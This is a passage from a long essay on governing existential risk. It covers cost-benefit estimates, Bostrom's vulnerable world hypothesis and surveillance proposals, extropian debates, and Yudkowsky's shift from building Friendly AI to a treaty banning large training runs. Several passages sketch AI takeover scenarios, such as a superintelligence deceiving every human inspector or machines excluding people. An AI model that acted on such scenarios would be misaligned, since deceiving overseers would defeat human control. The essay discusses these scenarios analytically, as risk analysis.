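Shulman and Thornley make the same kind of calculation for a real package of measures, which includes prototype vaccines, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, research on AI safety and taking American missiles off high alert. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least a tenth of a percentage point. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, the package would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years. About four-fifths of that benefit would go to Americans already alive.

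They chose the lowest value of a life and the highest discount rate in official use. With less cautious inputs, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. The weak point is their assumption that the package would reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which they defend mainly by saying that it is a low bar. With their cautious inputs, the costs exceed the benefits if the reduction is below about 0.06 points. Using Ord's estimates, they put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85 per cent, so 0.06 points would be a small part of it. Someone who thinks the total is only 0.05 per cent would reject the package even if it removed the risk entirely.

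Their figures for ordinary pandemics rest on firmer evidence. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred roughly once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year to Americans, whereas the country spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019.

### Why large countries still spend too little

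Free-riding between countries doesn't fully explain why states buy too little protection, because a large country would still gain from buying the protection that pays for itself. Shulman and Thornley think the United States doesn't do so because people also free-ride within a country. Someone who campaigns for safer laboratories spends their own time and money but receives a tiny share of the benefit. Politicians also have little to gain. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *thinking about thinking about existential*, observes that voters reward leaders for responding to a crisis but almost never for preventing one, because they seldom ask what would otherwise have happened.

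The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argues in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* that the failure to prevent rare catastrophes needs a separate explanation. In the tragedy of the commons, fishermen see the stock shrinking, and each keeps fishing because the others do. They can learn from the loss and agree on limits. In the tragedy of the uncommons, people misjudge a danger because it is so rare. They can't recall an example, so it seems unlikely, and they feel numb when the number of victims is very large. The threat of punishment is also weak when the disaster might leave no court to impose it.

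Wiener's diagnosis is a reason not to rely on treaties alone, because governments won't negotiate about a danger they don't perceive. A world government would neglect the danger too if its officials also failed to perceive it. Like Bostrom, Wiener argues for precaution because people can't learn from such events, and he thinks this is a better reason than uncertainty.

Refuges might let a few thousand people survive a catastrophe and rebuild. The present generation has less reason to fund them than any other measure, because they would save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley propose persuading citizens to pay for refuges out of concern for the future. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, the government could spend about $1.65 billion a year on refuges without asking anyone to pay more than they wanted to.

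### When one country can undo the work of the rest

One capable country can deflect an asteroid for everybody. Economists call this a "best-shot" public good because the most successful effort determines the result. A ban on a machine that could copy itself and consume the biosphere is a "weakest-link" good because its success depends on the least careful country. If a laboratory in another country ignores the ban, American spending can't make up for it.

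Suppose that 195 governments sign a treaty banning a dangerous machine, and that each independently has a 99 per cent chance of enforcing it. The chance that all of them enforce it is 0.99<sup>195</sup>, or about 14 per cent. If each is 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance rises to about 82 per cent. In practice, few countries could build such a machine, which makes the ban easier to enforce, but more countries can build it as the technology gets cheaper.

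Bostrom doubted that other countries could simply pay reluctant governments to join a treaty. Each holdout knows that everyone else's safety depends on its signature, so it has a reason to keep raising its price. Countries could therefore fail to agree on a treaty even if all of them would be better off with one.

### Force as a last resort

Bostrom concluded that a powerful state or coalition should be ready to act without general consent. He imagined a case in which a leading laboratory had just built an assembler, designs for dangerous replicators were on the internet, other laboratories would soon catch up, and defences were years away. He hoped most countries would agree to limit and monitor assemblers until defences existed. The coalition would press the rest to join, then threaten them, and finally use force.

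In this situation, he wrote, a state's mere decision to go ahead without adequate regulation "must be interpreted as an act of aggression". He thought that decision would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He believed the attack should do no more than the danger required, and that the coalition might owe compensation to people who had no say in their leaders' actions. He wanted the public to discuss such cases well in advance, because democracies would otherwise hesitate until it was too late.

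No real government would know as much as the example assumes, though if the coalition did, it would be hard to say that it should do nothing. A year after the paper came out, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors afterwards found no stockpiles. The more governments claim a right to act alone, the more likely it is that one acts on a mistake. If five governments each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly seeing such an emergency, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent.

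A target with nuclear weapons could also strike back, so the attempt to prevent one catastrophe might cause another. Wiener warns about such trade-offs between risks. Bostrom's conditions of last resort and minimum force are sensible, but the government that wants to attack would itself judge whether it had met them. His case for discussing the question beforehand seems right even to someone who would forbid such attacks, because people can agree on standards of evidence more calmly before a crisis than during one.

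### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom thought that nobody could permanently stop a technology with large commercial value. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. In biology, for example, he wanted to increase research on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

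The aim is to shorten the time between the arrival of a weapon and a defence against it. If that period lasts ten years and carries a 2 per cent risk each year, the total risk is about 18 per cent. Delaying the weapon by three years and bringing the defence forward by five would leave two years of exposure and a risk of about 4 per cent. Even an imperfect ban helps by delaying the weapon.

Of Bostrom's 2002 recommendations, developing protective technologies before dangerous ones depends least on general agreement, since one government or foundation can pay for a vaccine. The main difficulty is knowing which technologies protect. Australian researchers, for example, were working on pest control when they made a mousepox virus deadlier. Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period before defences against replicators were ready. Replicators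 have not been built, and AI now heads most lists of threats, so that recommendation looks much less safe than it did. Bostrom later acknowledged that if no defence is possible, a better order of inventions only postpones the danger.

His remaining proposals were more modest. He suggested more money for tracking asteroids, a public watchdog to review hazardous physics experiments, and better disease monitoring. He also wanted governments to move gradually from relying on their own strength for security to relying on an international system that could prevent arms races.

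### From a coalition to a singleton

Bostrom thought one danger on his list required every society to act, not just a coalition. In his evolutionary "whimper", beings with hobbies lose out to rivals who have none and so grow faster. A tax on the rivals' extra growth would let the hobbyists keep up. But if even one society refused to impose the tax, its members would eventually outgrow everyone else.

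The tax therefore has the same weakness as the ban on replicators, and it would have to last as long as civilisation did. For that reason, Bostrom thought it might require a singleton, a world order with one agency at the top. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or a superintelligence able to enforce basic rules. It could in principle set a few rules and leave everything else to smaller communities.

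That breadth makes the idea less alarming than it first sounds, but also less useful as a recommendation. Singletons differ in who runs them and how those people can be removed, and a voter needs to know both before deciding whether to support a world authority.

### A vulnerable world

Bostrom returned to the need for joint action in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

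Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. Bombs actually require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and Bostrom attributes this to luck.

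Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many pursue money or power, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

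Bostrom separates the ways in which a technology could do this:

| Type | Source of the danger | Imagined case | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few destructive people can easily get the means | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a weapon | Whichever nuclear power strikes first survives almost unharmed | Global governance |
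| 2b | Very many people gain from doing something slightly harmful | Emissions warm the Earth by 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 | Global governance, sometimes with policing |
| 0 | People go ahead together without seeing a hidden danger | A physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter | More care beforehand |

Bostrom considers gentler remedies and finds them too weak to give general protection. Stopping all invention would mean permanent stagnation, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. Making people kinder would help with Type 2a, where a few governments matter, but would hardly help with Type 1. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or a million. If each tenfold step in that range is equally likely, halving the number of would-be attackers lowers the chance of devastation by only about 5 percentage points, because it covers about a third of one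 of the six steps.

That leaves two remedies. The first is preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing mass destruction. Bostrom imagines an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious activity to officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that this would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

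Global governance means an authority that can settle the gravest disputes between states. It might order the destruction of all nuclear weapons and send inspectors to make sure nobody rebuilt them. Some dangers would require both global governance and surveillance of citizens within each country. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that refused to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else.

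Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He calls his argument a considerable reason for stronger policing and governance, but does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against them. The argument's strength depends on how likely a black ball is. No known civilisation has destroyed itself with its own invention, though Bostrom would answer that one case would be enough.

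### The risk of permanent tyranny

The strongest objection is that a world authority could become an endless tyranny, which Bostrom himself lists as an existential catastrophe. If everyone wore a camera around their neck, the authority would be very hard to overthrow. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group ever captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". Libertarian transhumanists object to such an authority even when it works as planned.

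Bostrom's threshold for devastation makes the problem worse, because humanity could recover from many of the events it covers but not from a permanent tyranny. He counts any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The forum post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* points out that most definitions would class such events as global catastrophes.

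Suppose that without stronger governance there is a 50 per cent chance of devastation, and that one such disaster in ten leads to a collapse with no recovery, so the existential risk is 5 per cent. A surveillance state that removed this danger but had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny would fail Bostrom's rule, Maxipok, although it would save about 600 million lives in expectation. People now alive might still choose it, and Bostrom set the threshold for devastation low because he thought many reasonably would.

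A reasonable reply is that a black ball would remain a threat after the first disaster. Survivors would remember how to make the weapon, or rediscover it, and each new disaster could cause permanent collapse. If no defence ever became possible, a 10 per cent risk of tyranny could be the smaller danger. Nobody has a good estimate of either risk, so comparing them clarifies the disagreement but does not resolve it.

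### Can surveillance wait until it is needed?

Even a government that never became a tyranny could misuse the tags. Bostrom mentions despots who could protect themselves from rebellion, majorities that could hound people with unpopular beliefs, and citizens who would stop saying anything provocative. Innocent people would also go to prison. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people worldwide, would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean at least 800,000 innocent prisoners.

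His picture includes safeguards, with software blurring intimate images and other people and machines watching the officers. He argues only for the power to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. But the same cameras would record everything else, and a later government could change the rules about what officers look for.

Bostrom argues against waiting for clear evidence of a black ball before building a surveillance system, although waiting would avoid these drawbacks for now. The system would take many years to build, while the warning might come only days or even hours ahead if someone posted a simple recipe online. States could build the system early and keep it mostly switched off. He admits that this could make oppression more likely, and quotes a warning that such a system, once in place, would be "difficult to dismantle".

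More surveillance could make war between states more dangerous. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own people. If states gain stronger control at home without better ways to settle disputes with each other, Type 1 dangers might therefore decrease while Type 2a dangers increase.

Narrower measures carry less of this risk. Bostrom suggests checking the backgrounds of people who work in some kinds of biological laboratory, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone. These measures would not stop every black ball, but they cover one of the most likely sources and would leave most people unmonitored. They seem preferable to broader measures until there is better evidence of a more general danger.

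### Whose security?

In *Existential Security* (2020), the political scientist Nathan Alexander Sears proposed that governments pursue "existential security", the protection of humankind as a whole from threats of its own making. This differs from national security, which protects a state, and from human security, an idea that the United Nations promoted in the 1990s, which protects individuals from threats such as hunger and violence. Sears argued that treating threats to humankind as matters of national security could make them worse. A government that builds more weapons to feel safer may well raise the chance of a war that destroys everyone. Ord instead uses "existential security" to mean a lasting state of low existential risk.

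Sears's proposal addresses a fault in Bostrom's 2002 advice, which assumed that a powerful state acting in the common interest would recognise what that interest was. But governments also invoke "security" when they want to suspend ordinary rules, and a threat to all humanity would give them an especially strong excuse. Sears names humankind as the thing to protect but leaves open who may speak for it. If the strongest governments do, they could use existential security to justify the same pre-emptive attacks as before. Requiring every state's consent would let a single state block action, which is the problem that led Bostrom to consider force.

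## Why did other transhumanists trust individuals, markets and small groups?

Many extropians, the libertarians of the transhumanist movement, would have feared Bostrom's world authority more than the dangers it was supposed to prevent. They expected free people to solve most problems better than any planner could.

### Order that nobody plans

More (1991) argued in *Order Without Orderers* that because transhumanists wanted such radical changes, they had a duty to accept some constraints on how they pursued them. One was respect for spontaneous order, a pattern that emerges from many people's separate decisions without anyone designing it. Market prices are the usual example. If frost ruins part of the coffee crop, the price rises and millions of people drink a little less, even if they never hear about the frost. A planner would have to gather all that information first. A planner's mistakes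 would also affect everyone at once, whereas most mistakes by a single firm or town stay small.

More went further than most libertarians. Bell and Taillandier quote his description of extropianism as "a micro-politics, a politics of individual behaviour", and report that he criticised all formal political organisations, including libertarian parties. According to Freespeak's message to the extropians' list (*Pemes*, 1998), More's 1990 article "Deep Anarchy" had the subtitle "an eliminativist view of 'the state'". An eliminativist about the state thinks that it doesn't really exist. If the state is only people behaving in certain ways, they can weaken it by behaving differently, without winning an election.

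Some extropians would have kept a minimal state, but most wanted private companies to take over policing, defence and the issuing of money, with contracts to protect property. Others hoped to leave existing states behind. More's co-founder Tom W. Bell proposed Extropia, a voluntary community in international waters, while More had greater hopes for settlements in space.

Leaving a state is a poor response to existential risk, though a reasonable one to bad government. A virus that spread worldwide could reach people in a floating city, and a careless laboratory there could endanger everyone on land. Even if the settlers accepted that danger, they could not consent to it for the rest of humanity.

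The extropians argued about these ideas among themselves. In July 1996 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected on their list that free markets tend towards monopoly, citing Microsoft. More denied that Microsoft's success harmed everyone. He also acknowledged that planned orders such as companies had an important place, and that a spontaneous order was not always a good one. That August, Peter McCluskey questioned More's claim that governments were not examples of spontaneous order, arguing that accidents and false beliefs had helped to produce them.

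Goertzel's objection matters more for superintelligence than for office software, because if the first company to build a superintelligence could shut out every competitor, the market would have produced a singleton, the single top-level authority that extropians least wanted. More later replaced "Spontaneous Order" in his list of principles with "Open Society", which put more emphasis on the rule of law and the dispersal of power.

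### Hughes and the democratic state

The sociologist James Hughes wanted many of the same technologies but trusted elected governments to manage them. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he defended each person's right to change their own body and mind. He also wanted public authorities to make sure that enhancements were safe and that poor people could get them. He and Bostrom founded the IEET that year to promote this kind of politics, which Hughes called democratic transhumanism.

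In a 2007 essay, Hughes proposed international regulation of technologies that could kill everyone. His plan suits dangers that cross borders better than More's politics of individual behaviour does. But it is harder to make democratic than national regulation, because no world electorate exists to dismiss a bad global regulator the way citizens can vote out a national government.

### Bill Joy asks scientists to stop

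In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but Joy expected the newer technologies to need little more than knowledge. Companies were already developing them for profit.

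He rejected escaping into space because most people would stay behind and the settlers might take the danger with them. He also rejected Drexler's shields, tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators, because a faulty shield might attack the biosphere itself. That left relinquishment, his term for giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

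Joy's model was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons, which was followed by treaties against biological and chemical weapons. For the newer technologies, he wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, and he admitted that these would threaten privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to follow a strong ethical code, like the Hippocratic oath for doctors, and to report violations even at great personal cost. He wrote that he would have to stop his own work if he came to believe that it made the world more dangerous.

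Joy's historical example supports only part of his plan. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, helped by the treaty's lack of inspections. The United States may still have been right to give up weapons that poorer countries and terrorists could have copied. But the plan also required other countries to stop, and the treaty did not stop the Soviet Union.

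The inventor Ray Kurzweil had helped to alert Joy to these dangers and often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of many separate efforts to make things smaller, so there was no single project to stop. He also argued that a broad ban would drive research underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people.

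Kurzweil instead proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment. Engineers would agree not to build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. They might also adopt a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in which each machine has to get its copying instructions from a secure central computer and can't multiply without them. He also proposed regulators, defences specific to each technology and computer-assisted police surveillance, so he trusted the state much more than the extropians did.

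He took some comfort from computer viruses, which he estimated did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers and networks did good. But programmers had learned to stop viruses by trial and error, which would not be possible with a replicator able to destroy the biosphere.

### More's answer and the proactionary principle

More had replied to Joy that May in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called worldwide relinquishment unworkable because six billion people would never agree to give up such large medical, economic and military benefits, and because governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are much easier to detect. He argued that a partial ban would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to the rest. He wanted open societies to develop the technology faster and put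 more work into defences.

More also argued that relinquishment was unethical. He described ageing as a "serial extinction" that kills people one at a time, and thought delaying research would prolong it. He added that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate".

| | Individuals | Scientists and engineers | Governments |
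|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Refuse dangerous work | Follow an ethical code and report violations | Agree on limits and inspect laboratories |
| Kurzweil | Keep developing useful technology | Avoid a few especially dangerous designs | Regulate and watch for misuse |
| More | Improve themselves and merge with their machines | Build defences and choose safer designs voluntarily | Let open societies stay ahead |

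More and Kurzweil disagreed less than their language suggests. Like Kurzweil, More accepted voluntary limits on inherently dangerous designs where safer ones were available, but he did not think anyone could apply such limits to the whole world.

In 2004 More turned his case into the proactionary principle, a response to the precautionary principle, which in its strictest form forbids a new technology until its makers prove it safe. More's rule requires anyone who proposes a restriction to weigh the losses it would cause as seriously as the harm it might prevent. If a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year, three extra years of tests would lead to 30,000 deaths, so the tests would need to prevent at least that much harm.

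The proactionary principle allows restrictions that are proportionate to the danger. Applied consistently, it could support a ban on a technology with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. More's opposition to such bans therefore depends on his estimates of the danger and on how much he values freedom to invent, which the principle also requires decision-makers to protect.

The futurist David Wood examined one of those estimates in 2023, when More wrote that AI offered an existential opportunity as well as a risk. More had borrowed a list of eight conditions that supposedly all had to hold before AI could cause a catastrophe. For instance, the AI had to be deceptive, uncontrollable and able to improve itself. If each condition has an independent 50 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is 0.5<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.4 per cent.

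Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, replied that there are many routes to catastrophe, so their probabilities add up. Someone might hack a safe system, or several systems might interact in unforeseen ways. Four independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each would give a total risk of about 34 per cent. Multiplying probabilities is correct for the steps along one route, but Wood is right that the total has to include the other routes. The eight conditions are also not independent, since a system that can improve itself is more likely to become hard to control. Some may not be necessary, because an AI need not be unique to be dangerous.

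Wood wanted regulators to allow trial and error when a failure would do only local harm, and to be much more cautious when it could cause worldwide ruin. This approach keeps much of the free experimentation that More valued, but someone has to decide beforehand which experiments could cause ruin on that scale.

### Yudkowsky's three kinds of plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gave a different reason for trusting small groups. In his chapter for Bostrom and Ćirković's collection, he sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate.

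| Kind of plan | Who must cooperate | Example | His view in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Everyone, because one defector can defeat it | Every researcher gives up a dangerous technology | Impossible |
| Majoritarian | Most people in a large group, such as voters or states | A law that penalises researchers whose AI causes damage | Possible, but slow and dependent on luck |
| Local | A few people with enough talent and money | A small team builds a safe AI | Usually the most practical |

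He thought raising a hundred million dollars would be difficult, but far easier than bringing about global political change. But the technology determines which kind of plan can work. A majoritarian plan, which needs most researchers to comply, might be enough if no single AI could cause a global catastrophe, because safe systems would outnumber and contain the others. It would fail if one AI could kill everyone, even if most researchers had obeyed the law.

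Yudkowsky expected AI to become superhuman in a sudden jump. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine might improve itself, then use its greater intelligence to do so again. The first system to pass some threshold might then decide the future of life on Earth, much as humans came to dominate the planet while their close relatives, chimpanzees, did not. If that system were what Yudkowsky called a Friendly AI, one that reliably acted for humanity's benefit, it could protect people from any later, hostile ones, so a small team would need to succeed only once, as long as it did so before anyone else.

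He also described a situation in which no plan would work, because one hostile AI could destroy humanity but no friendly AI could stop people from building more. He compared this to dealing cards until the ace of clubs appears. If each new system had an independent 1 in 52 chance of being hostile, the chance of at least one hostile system would pass 50 per cent with the thirty-sixth system.

The local plan required a small team to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, finish before less careful rivals, and choose goals that everyone else could live with. Success was less likely if others believed the same theory, because each team would have a reason to hurry. If ten equally fast teams were competing and only one took enough care, the careful team would have a 10 per cent chance of finishing first.

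The plan was local only in that a handful of programmers would carry it out. They would in effect have created a singleton for the whole world without asking anyone's consent. Yudkowsky's position in 2008 was therefore very different from More's, although both preferred private effort to politics.

### From building it first to banning it

By 2023 Yudkowsky was calling in *Time* magazine for an international ban on large AI training runs. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a forum post, summarises their proposal as an immediate, verified, worldwide halt to large-scale AI development, which would apply even to safety-minded Western companies. Governments would sign treaties, gather computing hardware in places they could monitor,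 and stop research that might lead to superintelligence.

Yudkowsky still believed that a single AI could kill everyone, but he no longer believed that a small team could make one safe. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that he now regards Friendly AI as a failed project, because researchers build today's systems without being able to see how they work inside. If nobody can build a safe superintelligence, there is no point in being the first to build one.

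His own 2008 scheme suggests an objection, since he wrote there that halting a technology tends to require a unanimous plan, which is impossible. The ban is meant to avoid this problem by relying on hardware, because training the most capable systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which governments can track much more easily than ideas. Most states, including the most powerful, would have to agree and force the rest to comply, so the ban would be a majoritarian plan, much like Bostrom's coalition against replicators.

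Soares and the podcast host Jim Rutt discussed how the proposed treaty compares to limits on uranium enrichment. Rutt tentatively thought the treaty was a mistake. The comparison is useful because enrichment and AI training both need large, specialised facilities. But chips have many more ordinary uses than enriched uranium, and better software can achieve the same result with fewer chips. The treaty would therefore also have to restrict research, which is harder to inspect than a facility.

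The institute kept the transhumanist hope when it changed its plan. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, told Clearer Thinking in May 2026 that it would be great if people eventually built a superintelligence that they could steer to good ends. Someone with that goal can see a ban as a delay, though nobody knows how long it would have to last.

### Would a pause concentrate power?

In 2025 Yudkowsky spent four hours debating the ban with Mark Miller, a computer scientist and senior fellow of the Foresight Institute. Christine Peterson, the institute's co-founder, moderated. According to a summary reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Yudkowsky wanted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, while Miller argued that a pause would increase the chance of a superintelligent singleton, which he considered the greatest danger.

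A pause might have this effect in at least two ways. The authority enforcing it would need great power over computing, and might keep that power or use it to build the forbidden system itself. Open research would also stop while secret projects continued, so the first group to break the ban might gain a much larger lead than it would if many groups were competing.

Mark Miller of the Foresight Institute has spent much of his career designing secure software and computer systems that work like markets. He compares his alternative to the separation of powers in a constitution. A constitution gives officials limited powers and sets institutions to check one another, so it does not depend on finding rulers with perfect values. In the book *Gaming the Future*, he and his co-authors argued at length for having many AI systems, each with limited permissions, constrain each other in the same way.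 The seL4 operating system, whose core has a mathematical proof of correctness, already keeps programs separate so that a fault in one need not spread to the others.

They also warned that the mere prospect of a singleton could start a war. A nuclear power that expected a rival to gain control of the world through AI would have a reason to attack first, even if it was wrong about what AI could do. This is a good argument against Yudkowsky's 2008 plan, but less clearly one against his 2025 plan, because a ban that both sides could verify would give them less reason to fear a sudden takeover.

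*Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a reply to the book, calls it very optimistic about AI systems cooperating. Another reader pointed out that voluntary exchange has been good for humans but not for orangutans, who have little to offer us. Superintelligent systems might keep one another in check and still exclude people from that arrangement. Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller* lists coalition dynamics among the topics the two men discussed. Miller's constitution would protect humans only if they kept some power that the machines could not ignore, and it is hard to say what that would be once machines did everything better.

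### An extropian reunion

On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky joined More, the philosopher Anders Sandberg and the designer Natasha Vita-More in an online discussion connected with Humanity+. All four had been active on the extropians' list around the turn of the century. In the discussion, More emphasised the danger of not using advanced AI, which might save people alive today from dying of old age. According to Mindplex, whose writer openly takes the transhumanist side, Yudkowsky wanted the United States and China to be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke a treaty, and would count that as a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

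The others preferred the "Swiss cheese" approach, in which several imperfect safeguards each catch failures that others miss. If five independent safeguards each stop 90 per cent of failures, only one failure in 100,000 gets past them all. The approach is much more convincing for laboratory accidents than for an intelligent opponent, because a superintelligence that could deceive one human inspector might deceive all five, and five layers would then be little better than one.

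Vita-More's Human+ AI Project, which organised the event, accused Yudkowsky of treating a possibility as a certainty. He often uses the example of a machine that is told to make paperclips and kills everyone to make more paperclips from their atoms. The project objected that this assumes rigid goals and ignores the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. The objection is fair against anyone who treats the story as a forecast, but it answers the underlying worry only if people notice the machine's faults while they can still correct them.

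The panel also discussed "Moore's Law of Mad Science", a joke that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If this were literally true, a threshold of 160 would fall to 150 in fifteen years, and the number of people above it would rise from about 250,000 to 3.4 million on the usual IQ scale. Supporters of caution can cite this to argue for control. Others on the panel proposed a "technological immune system" in response, including vaccines against engineered diseases, which resembles Drexler's shields of 1986. It would work only if defences could keep up with attackers.

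### Facts and values

According to More, he and Joy disagreed about both facts and values, and he was probably right. They disagreed sharply about whether relinquishment could work. More also said that better odds of survival would not be enough to persuade him to accept relinquishment, so evidence alone could not have settled their dispute.

Yudkowsky and Miller seem to disagree mainly about facts. According to the summary of their debate, they have similar long-term goals, and both fear a superintelligence that nobody can restrain. Miller thinks a ban would bring one closer, while Yudkowsky thinks open development would. Better evidence about whether several AI systems can restrain one another, or whether governments can detect secret training, ought to change at least one of their minds.

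The argument between Yudkowsky and More about ageing also depends largely on how likely superintelligence is to cause extinction. About 170,000 people die each day, or 1.24 billion over twenty years. Suppose a safe superintelligence built now would prevent all those deaths, and a twenty-year ban would remove all risk of extinction. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the ban would save lives on balance if the risk without it were above about 15 per cent. Yudkowsky puts the risk far above that, while someone who put it at 1 per cent would side with More.

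*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a forum post defending the book, argues that it is hard to be more than 90 per cent sure of every hopeful assumption behind a race to superintelligence, which leaves a double-digit chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that Yudkowsky and Soares were not arguing for a 10 per cent chance, and that he knew nobody who put the risk at 10 per cent and also thought only a global moratorium could reduce it. How much risk reduction would justify a ban still depends on values. Someone who counts future generations would accept a twenty-year ban for a much smaller reduction, while someone who thinks freedom matters more than survival might reject it even at 15 per cent.

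How many people could cause a disaster is a factual question, and the answer can change. If only a few companies and governments can build a dangerous AI, they can watch one another under a treaty without monitoring every citizen. If millions of people could build one at home, enforcing a ban would require something close to Bostrom's universal surveillance, and Miller's fear of concentrated power would matter more. If no single group could do irreparable damage, local experiments and shared defences might be enough. The answer can also differ between technologies, so a person could consistently want an international ban on superintelligence and leave most of biotechnology to laboratories and their regulators.

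## What can one person do, and is anyone obliged to?

Suppose again that a $10 billion programme would lower the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. Someone who gives it $1,000 pays for a ten-millionth of the work. If every dollar does equal good, the gift lowers the chance of extinction by 10<sup>−7</sup> × 10<sup>−4</sup> = 10<sup>−11</sup>, or one in a hundred billion. Safety is a public good, so almost all of the benefit goes to other people, and the donor has to decide whether such a small reduction is worth $1,000 for their sake.

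### A small chance times a vast future

The answer depends mostly on how many lives are at stake. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup>. The supercluster could therefore support 10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup> minds at a time. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10<sup>38</sup> possible lives. For readers who doubt that computers could have minds, he also supposed ten billion biological people around each star, or 10<sup>23</sup> in all.

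His 2013 figure of 10<sup>16</sup> lives requires no space travel. The table multiplies each estimate by the donor's 10<sup>−11</sup>.

| Who counts | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 0.08 |
| A billion people at a time on Earth for a billion years | 10<sup>16</sup> | 100,000 |
| Biological people across the supercluster, for one century | 10<sup>23</sup> | 1 trillion |
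| Computer minds across the supercluster, for one century | 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |

If only people alive today count, the donor pays $12,500 per life. Malaria bed nets are a better buy, saving a life for about $5,000 according to a GiveWell estimate that Thorstad (2023) quotes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. If the 10<sup>16</sup> future people also count, a life costs one cent. The difference comes entirely from what the donor believes about the future and about the value of people who do not yet exist.

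Bostrom put safety ahead of speed in settling space. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he estimated that one percentage point of extra safety would justify a delay of over ten million years, and he called reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians. For someone who cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway, he thought it was one very important cause among several, comparable to fighting poverty and disease, unless people now alive might live to enjoy the settlement of space.

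### From asteroids to careers

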